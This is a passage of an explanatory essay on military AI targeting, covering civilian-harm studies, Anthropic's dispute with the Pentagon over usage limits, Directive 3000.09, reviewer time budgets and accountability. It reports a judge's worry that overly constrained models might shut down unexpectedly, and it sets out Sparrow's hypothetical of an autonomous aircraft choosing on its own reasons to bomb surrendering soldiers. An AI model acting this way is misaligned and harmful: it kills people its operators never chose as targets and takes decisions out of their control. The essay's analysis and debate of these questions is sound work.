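A typical incident, with about two civilian casualties, led to roughly six additional violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. Casualties in other districts had no such effect, which suggested that the violence was local revenge rather than a general reaction to bad news. The researchers found no similar pattern in Iraq. But when Condra and Shapiro looked again in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), using more detailed Iraqi data from 2004 to 2009, they found that insurgent attacks rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents did. They think this is largely because civilians who are angry with one side tell the other where its enemies are.

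This is good evidence, but matching on past trends cannot rule out that commanders saw a fight coming and moved into a district just before it turned violent. More importantly, the researchers measured the consequences of harming civilians but not the harm that restraint can cause, and a commander needs to know both. For example, if troops hold their fire and a bomb-maker escapes, these studies do not count the bombs he goes on to build.

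Some evidence points the other way. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), Jason Lyall compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar villages that it had not. Insurgent attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. Indiscriminate violence seems able to suppress attacks in some places for a while, but a force that wants the villagers' help still has little reason to use it.

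Soldiers objected mainly that the new rules endangered their own lives. On 8 September 2009, insurgents ambushed American troops and their Afghan partners outside the village of Ganjgal. The troops called repeatedly for artillery. Jonathan Landay, a reporter who was with them, wrote that commanders refused, citing the rules, even though the troops had told them they were not near the village. Five Americans died, one of them weeks later from his wounds. Military investigators blamed negligent leadership at the battalion's command post.

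McChrystal's exception for self-defence should have covered Ganjgal. But an officer who expects an inquiry after every civilian death may refuse support that the rule allows. General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in 2010, responded sensibly to the soldiers' complaint by keeping the main limits and forbidding subordinate commanders to add their own without his approval.

Casualty totals do not show whether the directive put troops in more danger. American deaths in Afghanistan rose from about 155 in 2008 to about 500 in 2010, but the number of American troops there also roughly tripled, from about 32,000 to about 100,000. The risk per soldier therefore stayed about the same, even as the coalition pushed into more dangerous areas. The directive may still have led to deaths in particular fights.

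Restraint probably helped the coalition in Afghanistan overall, though some soldiers were harmed because of it. It is less clear how much restraint helps in an air campaign like the one in Iran, where American forces do not depend on tips from people near the targets. There, the case for restraint rests more on the value of civilians' lives and on legitimacy abroad.

### When AI could make restraint easier

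Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, answers the soldiers' objection in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argues that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. A drone can circle the farmhouse until the truck leaves, and if the enemy shoots it down, the force loses only the drone. Software might also help staff avoid mistaking civilians for fighters.

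How much a second check helps depends on how rare real targets are. Suppose 1,000 trucks use the roads around the town in a day and 5 of them are launchers. Software flags all 5 launchers, but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 995, or about 20, so only 5 of its about 25 alerts are right. If a second check wrongly passes one false alarm in twenty, about one false alarm remains. The second check helps this much only if it is independent of the first. Two programs that rely on the same old satellite picture are likely to make the same mistake.

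Wes Bryant, who called in thousands of strikes for American special operations forces and later advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told The Intercept that the first image and intelligence on a target are "just the start". Staff should then corroborate them with other intelligence and look at the target and any civilians nearby in as close to real time as possible. AI could reduce the work involved in both steps. But it would have to be good at recognising civilians as well as weapons, because if it misses civilians near a target, it gives the commander no reason to wait.

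Commanders decide whether to use the time that faster search saves for restraint. They could use it to watch the farmhouse or to find more targets, and finding more targets is very tempting when they are under pressure to show results. When a launcher is about to fire on a town, there may be no time to wait, however good the software is.

### The 2025 cuts to civilian-harm programmes

In 2022 Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, approved a plan to make protecting civilians a regular part of American operations. It put specialists in military headquarters and led to a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which was to study past incidents and advise commanders. Congress wrote the center into law that December. The specialists and the center's staff were responsible for regularly checking whether the no-strike lists were current and the damage estimates realistic.

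Hegseth cut these programmes back during 2025, in what The Intercept describes as an effort to "gut" them. Bryant, the centre's senior adviser on targeting, left that year. Hegseth has long argued that lawyers and restrictive rules endangered troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, where he served. In March 2026, during the Iran war, he promised "No stupid rules of engagement" and called the campaign the most lethal and precise in history.

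He is right that rules can endanger soldiers, as Ganjgal showed. But the programmes he cut did not write the rules of engagement, and removing the people who check for errors does little to protect anyone under fire. Precision is also different from restraint, since a missile can land exactly where its crew aimed and still hit the wrong building.

The legal duties and the instruments remain in force, but fewer people now maintain them. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) called on the Pentagon in June to reinstate the programmes. By then the Senate Armed Services Committee had voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released several investigations into civilian harm. The limit would pressure him to explain past strikes but would not bring back the staff.

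### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's objections

For a time, the company Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, also set limits on what American forces could do with AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

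In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January, Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits. The company had concluded from training and testing Claude that the model was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it thought existing law was not written to address what AI had made possible. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

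The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how the country fights, while Congress and the courts decide what is lawful. A supplier that adds its own prohibitions, on this view, takes a share of that decision without answering to voters. Emil Michael, the department's head of research, also objected on practical grounds. He said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, which would be absurd if it had ten minutes to hit a launcher.

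Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage limits. Those limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and could not alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had it. This weakens the concern that a company could switch off a weapon mid-battle, but it also means the limits worked only as long as the Pentagon complied with the contract.

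On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. He threatened otherwise to designate the company a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which Congress had created to keep saboteurs and spies out of military systems.

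According to early commentary on Lawfare, a legal publication, the government had real reasons to worry about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier, but the designation went beyond the law. Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, with opposite results.

In San Francisco, Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government's views on AI, and had denied it a fair process. She noted that Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security days before he called it a threat, and that Michael had written to Amodei "we are very close here" the day after the designation. But she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

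The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the majority found the supply chain risk designation reasonable after the company's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. He also thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would "manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

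The judges disagreed partly about how much proof such a fear requires. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. That is a fair description, but in San Francisco the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The difference was that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic. The appeals court was willing to defer to that judgment, while Lin wanted evidence that the company might sabotage its product.

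Neither court had to decide whether suppliers should set such limits. The case for them is strongest where the supplier knows something the buyer does not. Few people would object if a helicopter manufacturer stated a maximum load, and Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare was partly like that. The Pentagon can reply that it tests each model before use and can judge its reliability itself. The limit on surveillance was more a political judgment about what a government may do to its citizens, which Congress is better placed to make. But if Congress does not act, the choice falls to the Pentagon and its suppliers.

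Even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits, they would still have allowed most AI targeting. The limit on autonomous killing let Claude help people choose targets. Amodei said that any use of Claude in the Minab strike would not have crossed the company's limits because "a human made that final call, not Claude" (quoted by Amnesty International USA).

In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was fast-tracking its move to other companies' models. By early October, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), it had stopped using Anthropic's tools, including Claude for intelligence analysis in the Maven system.

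Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company warned that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* page listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. A victory would remove the remaining designation, but it would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude again or accept any supplier's limits. Hegseth's January order and Trump's June memorandum leave the limits to the law and the Pentagon's own rules, such as Directive 3000.09.

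## Human judgment in written rules and in practice

The Pentagon's general standard for the human role in an attack is in Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the department reissued it in 2023. Other governments and campaigners prefer different wording, and the phrases differ in what they require of a person at the moment a weapon strikes.

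### Judgment, involvement and control

The American phrase is deliberately vague. In a 2016 statement that Just Security describes, US diplomats at the United Nations explained that the right level of judgment depends on the environment a weapon operates in, what it does, how much time there is and how it might fail. A ship's crew under missile attack in open water can reasonably switch a gun to automatic, since almost anything flying at the ship at missile speed is a threat. A commander who sends a drone to look for rocket launchers in a valley full of farms has much more to consider.

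The United Kingdom asks for "context-appropriate human involvement", a broader term than "judgment". A technician who loads a target list is involved in the attack, and so, arguably, is a lawyer who cleared the weapon years earlier. The phrase alone does not specify who must take part, or when.

Campaigners and many states call instead for "meaningful human control". Just Security considers this term as ambiguous as the American one, although it sounds stricter because someone who controls a weapon can normally still change what it does. A missile that nobody can recall after launch might fail this standard, or it might meet it if choosing the missile's target, search area and flight time counts as control.

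Judgment and control are different, and a person can have one without the other. Suppose a commander studies a valley for an hour, concludes that no civilian trucks are moving there tonight, and sends a drone to attack any launcher it finds before dawn. If jamming then cuts the link, the commander has exercised considerable judgment but can no longer stop the drone. An operator watching twenty drones on twenty small screens, with a button to abort each attack, can stop any of them but probably doesn't understand any one target well enough to know when to press the button.

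Real operations mix human judgment with machine autonomy. When Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens. According to Just Security, each drone also had onboard AI that could adjust its course, identify and prioritise targets, and continue the attack if it lost the signal. The operators chose late, when they could see the airfield, but their control might have ended before impact.

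The newest formula, that military AI decisions should involve humans, is also the loosest, because an officer who switches a system on in the morning is in a sense involved in everything it does that day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reported on 20 November that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted this agreement among the major achievements of President Trump's trip to Asia. The agreement is still useful because each government has less reason to cut its own review if it believes the other is keeping people involved.

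| Formula | Who uses it | What it asks of a person at the moment of attack | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | United States | Possibly nothing, if a commander judged the matter earlier | How much judgment, whose, and how long before the strike |
| "Context-appropriate human involvement" | United Kingdom | Possibly nothing, if people took part earlier | Which people, and what counts as taking part |
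| "Meaningful human control" | Campaigners and many states | On a strict reading, the ability to stop or redirect the weapon | When control is meaningful, and whether it can end at launch |
| Decisions "should involve humans" | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | Possibly nothing | Which decisions, and which humans |

The standard has good reason to vary by weapon, because a ship's crew could not use the gun's automatic mode when they needed it most if a person had to approve every shot. But outsiders can hardly ever show that a force has broken a flexible standard, and the department that buys the weapons also decides what is appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the reissued directive left its key terms ambiguous.

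Doctrine could supply some of the missing detail. The Pentagon requires the forces to establish doctrine, training and procedures for each system the directive covers. These rules could specify, for example, that a drone hunting for launchers may search at most ten square kilometres for up to half an hour, and only where an analyst has checked for civilians that day. An officer could then tell whether a mission complied.

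### What designers and testers have to do

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive's latest published text, places its main duty on the people who design weapons. They must build weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise judgment. A more general duty covers how well that judgment is exercised, requiring people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to take "appropriate care".

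Under the design requirements, the weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request more input from the operator. Its controls must clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs. Trained operators need feedback on the weapon's status and a clear procedure for switching functions off. The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain its technology and data sources, which is difficult for a weapon that relies on a large neural network.

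Testers then have to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. They look for unexpected behaviour and check that engineers can reprogram the system quickly with new data. If developers later change the software, testers must check that the change has not weakened any important safety feature.

The directive defines failure broadly enough to include human error, jamming and decoys as well as faulty code. The aim is to reduce "unintended engagements" to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission. The department adds that this does not mean minimizing risk by never engaging anything. An unintended engagement includes civilian harm beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, so testing can cover restraint as well as legality. If a commander intends to accept less harm than the law permits, an attack that causes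 more than the commander intended is a failure even if it was lawful.

The department gives no figure for an acceptable rate of unintended attacks, although it makes its research chief responsible for setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A lower acceptable rate requires much more testing. If a weapon makes no unintended attacks in 300 independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 1 in 100. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without one.

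Those trials are useful evidence only if they resemble the conditions in which the weapon will be used. A drone that passes 3,000 trials in the Nevada desert may still confuse launchers with logging trucks in a wet forest. Each substantial software change also weakens the earlier evidence. Hegseth's 30-day target for new AI models would leave little time to gather more, at least for models that control weapons.

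### Senior review and its exceptions

Senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before the forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second.

At the first review, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and takes account of the risk to anyone who is not a target. They also need a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they look at test results, training, the controls and a completed legal review. There must also be a system for noticing when changes in the weapon's data or surroundings could make it fail. If developers later change the algorithms, missions or target types so much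 that the earlier approval no longer covers the weapon, it must go through both reviews again.

None of this requires a person to approve each shot. Senior officials might approve a hunting drone in 2027 and clear it for use in 2029. In 2030, a commander authorises it to search a valley for an hour, and an operator launches it. The drone finds a truck, classifies it as a launcher and destroys it without anyone having looked at that truck. If the drone worked as designed and the commander had good reason to use it there, everyone may have complied with the directive.

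Even the Pentagon describes its policy as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published in June 2026, quotes a defence official as saying the policy means that "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, corrected the same mistake before the 2023 reissue. The official may have been describing how American forces actually operate, but a commander can change that practice much more easily than the deputy secretary can change the directive.

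The exemptions from senior review mostly cover weapons whose targets an operator has selected and defences that have to react very quickly. These invented examples show which systems would be exempt and which would need review.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that pursues only the launcher an operator selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches | No | It is a supervised defence against objects |
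| A supervised gun that picks out and fires at people approaching a base | Yes | The exemption for defences covers objects but not people |
| A device that automatically jams hostile drones | No | It uses non-lethal, non-physical force against objects |
| A drone that searches a valley and attacks any launcher it finds | Yes | It selects its own targets |
| A program that ranks targets for officers to approve | The directive does not apply | It is not a weapon system |

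In cases of "urgent military need", one of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The separate design and testing duties still apply, but the directive does not define urgent need or put a time limit on a waiver. The pressure to grant one will be greatest in wartime, when mistakes kill the most people. Human Rights Watch criticised the department for keeping waivers in 2023. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, records that Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of these waivers.

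Outsiders cannot easily tell how demanding the reviews are or whether they have stopped any weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, but it also found no direct denial from the Pentagon.

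### Targeting software outside the directive

The last row of the table matters most for current wars, because a program that recommends a thousand targets a day can influence many more deaths than a single hunting drone. Officers who use its recommendations must still follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. The department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, also call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from its staff, but they are very general and do not require three senior officials to examine the program before anyone uses it.

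In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software that directs many drones should count as an autonomous weapon system in its own right. The Pentagon's definition depends on what selects and engages the target, and such software could do both. They say officials tend to overlook this because they picture a drone or missile when they read the definition.

One strike by a small Ukrainian or Russian drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer to prepare the explosive, someone to watch the sensors, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and Bondar and Mande see software as the only way to run forces on that scale. If software takes over the flying, watching and planning, the commander's decision is the part that still needs a person for each strike. A force that is short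 of people will want to use fewer people for that too, even when there is plenty of time for a person to decide.

However, Bondar and Mande's proposal has a gap. The new definition would cover any agent that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". It would probably not cover a program that only recommends targets, because an officer has to approve each one, even if the officer spends just five seconds doing so. Bondar and Mande also describe the scope more broadly, as any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would cover the program, but it might also cover software that schedules fuel deliveries to an airbase.

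It would be better for the directive to cover software that nominates people or objects for attack, whether or not a human formally decides. A bill in the House of Representatives would go further by extending the directive to mission planning as well as target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change".

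### The revision due in September 2026

Trump's June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive, so the update was due on 3 September. No new version appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have finished one without announcing it, but the 2023 text remains the best available guide to American policy.

The White House gave only general guidance for the new directive. It should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and Hegseth must review it every year to keep up with the technology. A yearly review is an improvement on the 2023 edition, which could have stayed in force for up to ten years. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology is likely to be out of date within six months.

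The memorandum does not mention human judgment. It calls for "controllable" systems, which it defines as being able to monitor a system's actions and their results and to take corrective action. A force could satisfy that definition by discovering the day after a strike that its software had chosen a bad target, and then fixing the fault. The fix is worth making, but it does not help the people who were at the target. If the rewrite replaced judgment with controllability, it would weaken the standard considerably. The memorandum does not require that replacement, and Hegseth could easily keep both.

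People who know the directive well disagree about how much to worry. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change" in Trump's memorandum, and that it makes sense to update policy as technology changes. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who used to run the Pentagon's AI centre, thought 90 days was a tight deadline. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* is less reassuring. It interprets Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" of AI models as implying that he would reassess earlier restraints.

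The previous rewrite is a reason to expect only modest change, whether toward tighter or looser rules. It expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but according to Breaking Defense, it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. This time, whether the department brings targeting software under the directive probably matters more than how it rewords the definitions.

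### What an approval is worth

If the new directive required a named officer to approve every target, including those that software recommends, it would close the gap in the written rules. The protection it gave in practice would depend on what the officer did before approving.

The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead a reviewer to approve a bad recommendation or overlook something the software did not flag, such as a bus stopping outside a depot. Some reviewers make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it came from a machine.

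Automation bias is hard to spot in a force's ordinary records. If a program nominates 1,000 targets and 50 are mistakes, a careful reviewer who accepts all the sound targets and catches 80% of the mistakes approves 960 targets, including 10 mistakes. A reviewer who mostly trusts the program, and catches only 20% of the mistakes, approves 990, including 40 mistakes. Both reviewers approve nearly every target, so either might be called a rubber stamp, even though the second lets through four times as many mistakes.

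Approval rates alone are therefore weak evidence of the bias, because measuring it requires knowing which recommendations are wrong. A researcher can give officers the same cases with good advice, bad advice and no advice, and compare their decisions. If the officers reject a bad target 80% of the time unaided but only 50% of the time when software recommends it, the recommendation has made them worse at spotting mistakes.

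A force could run a similar test on its own staff by slipping fake targets into the queue, with a reliable way to remove them before anyone fires. It would need many fakes. If reviewers caught 16 of 20, the best estimate of their catch rate would be 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The fakes would also have to resemble the software's real mistakes, because reviewers who easily notice a launcher in a lake may still miss that a former barracks is now a school.

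### A time budget for 1,000 targets

How much reviewers can check depends on how much time they have. If 20 reviewers each work 12 hours a day, they have 14,400 minutes between them. If software nominates 1,000 targets a day, they have 14.4 minutes for each target, or 7.2 minutes per reviewer if two people must check each one. These numbers are invented, but the scale is realistic. NOTUS reports that American forces carried out 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, reportedly with Claude's help.

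An average of 14.4 minutes is about as long as the 15-minute review in the earlier example, which included collecting images and waiting for a lawyer. But nobody reviews targets for 12 hours without a break. If meals, handovers and computer trouble take a quarter of the shift, the average falls to 10.8 minutes, or 5.4 with two people.

Nominations also arrive at an uneven rate. Covering the whole day means that only ten of the twenty reviewers can be on duty at once. If 400 of the day's nominations arrive in three busy hours, those ten have 1,800 minutes in total, or 4.5 minutes per nomination. The commander can postpone the review of an ammunition depot, but not of a launcher that will be gone in ten minutes.

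Checking every target twice does not necessarily catch more mistakes if the number of reviewers stays the same, because each check gets half the time. If 50 of the 1,000 nominations are mistakes, and one reviewer spends 14.4 minutes on each nomination and catches 80% of the mistakes, 10 get through. If two reviewers instead spend 7.2 minutes each, work independently and each catch 60%, 8 get through, because 40% of the mistakes get past the first reviewer and 40% of those get past the second. But if the rush cuts each reviewer's catch rate to 50%, 12 or 13 get through, more than with a single longer check. The two arrangements let the same number through when each hurried reviewer catches about 55%.

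This assumes that the second reviewer actually checks again. Someone who can see a colleague's approval may just trust it. If the first reviewer catches 60% of the mistakes and the second catches only 10% of the rest, 18 mistakes get through. The force has then used all its reviewers' time and done worse than if each had worked alone. Hiding the first answer from the second reviewer would help and take no extra reviewer time.

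A better way to save time is to spend less of it on simple targets. Perhaps 800 of the 1,000 targets are fairly simple, such as isolated radar sites that analysts confirmed the day before, and reviewers can check each in 5 minutes. That takes 4,000 minutes and leaves 10,400 for the other 200, or 52 minutes each. This is enough time to fly a drone past a farmhouse, ask a lawyer and wait a while. The danger is that a wrong database entry will make a complicated target look simple, so reviewers will sort it with the simple ones and give it 5 minutes instead of 52.

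The commander could also ask for more people. If two reviewers each spent half an hour on every target, the force would need 84 reviewers. That is a lot of trained staff, though perhaps not for a military that can carry out 1,000 attacks in a day. The alternative is to nominate fewer targets. The original 20 reviewers could review 240 a day to the same standard.

### Information, competence and freedom to refuse

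Even 52 minutes does not help a reviewer who lacks the evidence to check a target. According to NOTUS, the outdated data behind the Minab strike labelled the school as a military facility. A reviewer who saw only that label and an AI model's confidence score would probably have approved the strike whether they had a minute or an hour. The date of the last check on the building, a recent picture and a note of any evidence against the label would have been more useful than extra time.

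The directive partly addresses this for weapons by requiring data sources that staff can audit. A person reviewing a recommendation also needs to know what data the software lacked. "No civilians detected" can mean that a drone watched the house all morning and saw nobody, or that no drone was available.

Reviewers also have to be competent enough to disagree with the AI. The services must certify that operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons have trained in what the system can do and how to exercise judgment over it. Reviewers of AI recommendations need similar training, plus enough targeting experience to notice subtle mistakes like those in the Air Force's DASH experiment. That experience may become rarer if junior officers learn the job by approving AI recommendations rather than picking targets themselves.

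A competent officer who has the time and the evidence must still be free to refuse. That freedom depends on incentives as well as orders. If a headquarters displays each team's strikes per day, a reviewer who sends back every tenth target will look slow. Under Hegseth's counter-drone memo, which Vincent described, officials must report refusals but not approvals. A similar rule for target reviewers would discourage them from refusing, though there is no sign that he plans one.

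A reviewer who can choose only between "strike" and "reject" may hesitate to reject a target that analysts spent days finding. A third option, sending the target back with a question, makes it easier to act on a doubt. The directive does not set a minimum time for a decision or protect operators who decline to fire, and both would be fairly simple to add to the revision.

### People also make mistakes without machines

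Defenders of AI targeting reasonably reply that AI-assisted officers should be judged by whether they make fewer and less serious mistakes than the same officers would make alone, not against an ideal reviewer. Analysts misread images long before they had software, and tired or frightened people make terrible decisions.

Officers who simply accept targeting software's advice might well make fewer mistakes than they did without it. If analysts working unaided choose a wrong target 10% of the time and the software does so 5% of the time, accepting its advice will halve their mistakes. The officers would still show automation bias, but they would be right to prefer the software to their old methods. Human review can even make things worse. If reviewers reject 100 of the software's 1,000 nominations at random, they remove, on average, 5 of the 50 bad targets and 95 good ones.

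Wrongly approving a target is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because a strike on a school cannot be undone. If reviewers wrongly reject a launcher, the force may get another chance at it, although the launcher may shell the town in the meantime. So it can make sense to keep reviewers who reject quite a few valid targets, as long as they also catch a large share of the invalid ones. Commanders and political leaders, rather than software, have to decide how many valid targets to give up for each invalid one avoided.

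The 5% figure may also be misleading, because software can repeat a mistake much faster than people can. Ten analysts who each misjudge a building will probably misjudge different ones for different reasons. If a program learns to treat a certain kind of roof as a sign of a weapons store, it may nominate every building in the country with that roof before anyone notices. Reviewers might spot the pattern after the third or fourth building if they talk to one another, but probably not if each sees only single targets for a few minutes at a time.

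A force can test whether reviewers help. It would need to compare people alone, software alone and people using software on a set of past cases in which investigators have established what was really there. The second DASH round made part of this comparison, but only for matching weapons to targets. Deciding whether the people in a farmhouse are soldiers is a different skill, so those results may not carry over to it.

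## Accountability for decisions made with machines

Even with good reviewers, a force that carries out a thousand strikes a day will sometimes kill the wrong people. Relatives and investigators will want to know who was responsible. "Responsible" has several meanings, and people who argue about AI in war often switch between them.

### One strike, four people

In this invented strike, a developer trained a program to recognise rocket launchers. She knew from tests that at dusk it sometimes mistook lorries carrying irrigation pipe for launchers, and she put a warning in the manual. A data analyst loaded a map on which a farmhouse appeared as an abandoned barn. He didn't check the entry, which was three years old. The commander authorised the unit to use the program and, when launchers kept getting away, cut the review time for each target from three minutes to 40 seconds.

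One evening the program flagged a lorry beside the farmhouse. The operator saw a blurred picture, the label "launcher" and the word "barn", and fired within the 40 seconds. The lorry was carrying pipe, and four people in the house died.

Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. All four people did, since the family would probably still be alive if any one of them had acted differently. Control is the power to change what happens. Blame depends on whether someone acted wrongly, given what they knew and could do. Legal liability means a court or military tribunal can punish a person or make someone pay. Accountability is broader, since a person may have to explain the decision even if the worst penalty they face is losing their post.

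| | Control | Blame | Legal liability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None by that evening | Little, since she gave a warning | Unlikely | Mainly to her employer |
| Data analyst | Over the map | Some, for trusting an old entry | Perhaps a disciplinary penalty | To his superior |
| Operator | For 40 seconds, with poor information | Little | Unlikely for an honest mistake | To the commander |
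| Commander | Over where the unit used the program and how long reviews lasted | A lot, if he knew about the pipe problem | Possible, if he knew and ignored it | For the whole strike |

Blaming one of the four does not by itself reduce the blame on the others. If the commander had read the warning and ignored it, the analyst would still be at fault for not checking the map.

### What commanders answer for

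Armed forces avoid some of these arguments by making one person accountable in advance. Under a long-standing military rule, commanders answer for everything their command does or fails to do. The U.S. Army's command regulation, *AR 600–20* (2025), makes new commanders responsible for all orders already in force. An officer who took over the unit on the morning of the strike would therefore answer for the 40-second limit, even though a predecessor had set it.

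The US Navy has a similar rule. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter by Lukas Filler from a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, gives the example of a captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently hits another ship. The Navy removes her from command, even if she has committed no crime, because she was supposed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her.

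Command responsibility in criminal law is much narrower because it concerns crimes by subordinates. According to *Command responsibility and failure to act*, a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross, superiors are criminally liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing or about to commit a war crime, had the power to prevent or punish it, and failed to take reasonable steps to do so. Real power over subordinates matters more than formal rank. The *Rome Statute*, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, applies the "should have known" test to military commanders. Civilian superiors, such as a defence minister, must have known or consciously disregarded clear information.

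If the operator had recognised the family on the screen and fired out of revenge, he would have committed a war crime. If the commander had heard him threaten to do it and left him at the console, a court could convict the commander too. In the original strike, none of the commander's subordinates committed a crime, so command responsibility does not apply. The commander still has to explain the strike to his superiors and may lose his post.

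Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa on 19 May 2026 that machines "can't be held accountable." He promised that a human would always be in the loop when his forces used violence, as Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026) reports. He also compared AI to a sling, whose user had to trust that the stone would hit the intended target. *AI in special operations will always have ‘a human in the loop’* (White and Schogol, 2026) quotes the comparison more fully.

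Bradley is right that a machine cannot be held responsible, so some human must answer for each attack, but it does not follow that a human must approve each shot. Filler argues that a commander who authorises a system to attack certain kinds of target within set limits remains responsible for the attacks it carries out. The comparison with a sling does not cover the difficult case, in which the system chooses the target, because a person using a sling has already chosen it.

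### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The best-known argument that nobody could fairly answer for some machines' choices comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft with advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

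1. A just war requires that someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses targets for reasons of its own, which its makers and users do not control.
3. Its programmers therefore cannot fairly bear responsibility for those choices.
4. Neither can the commander who sent it.
5. Nor can the machine, because nobody can punish it.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

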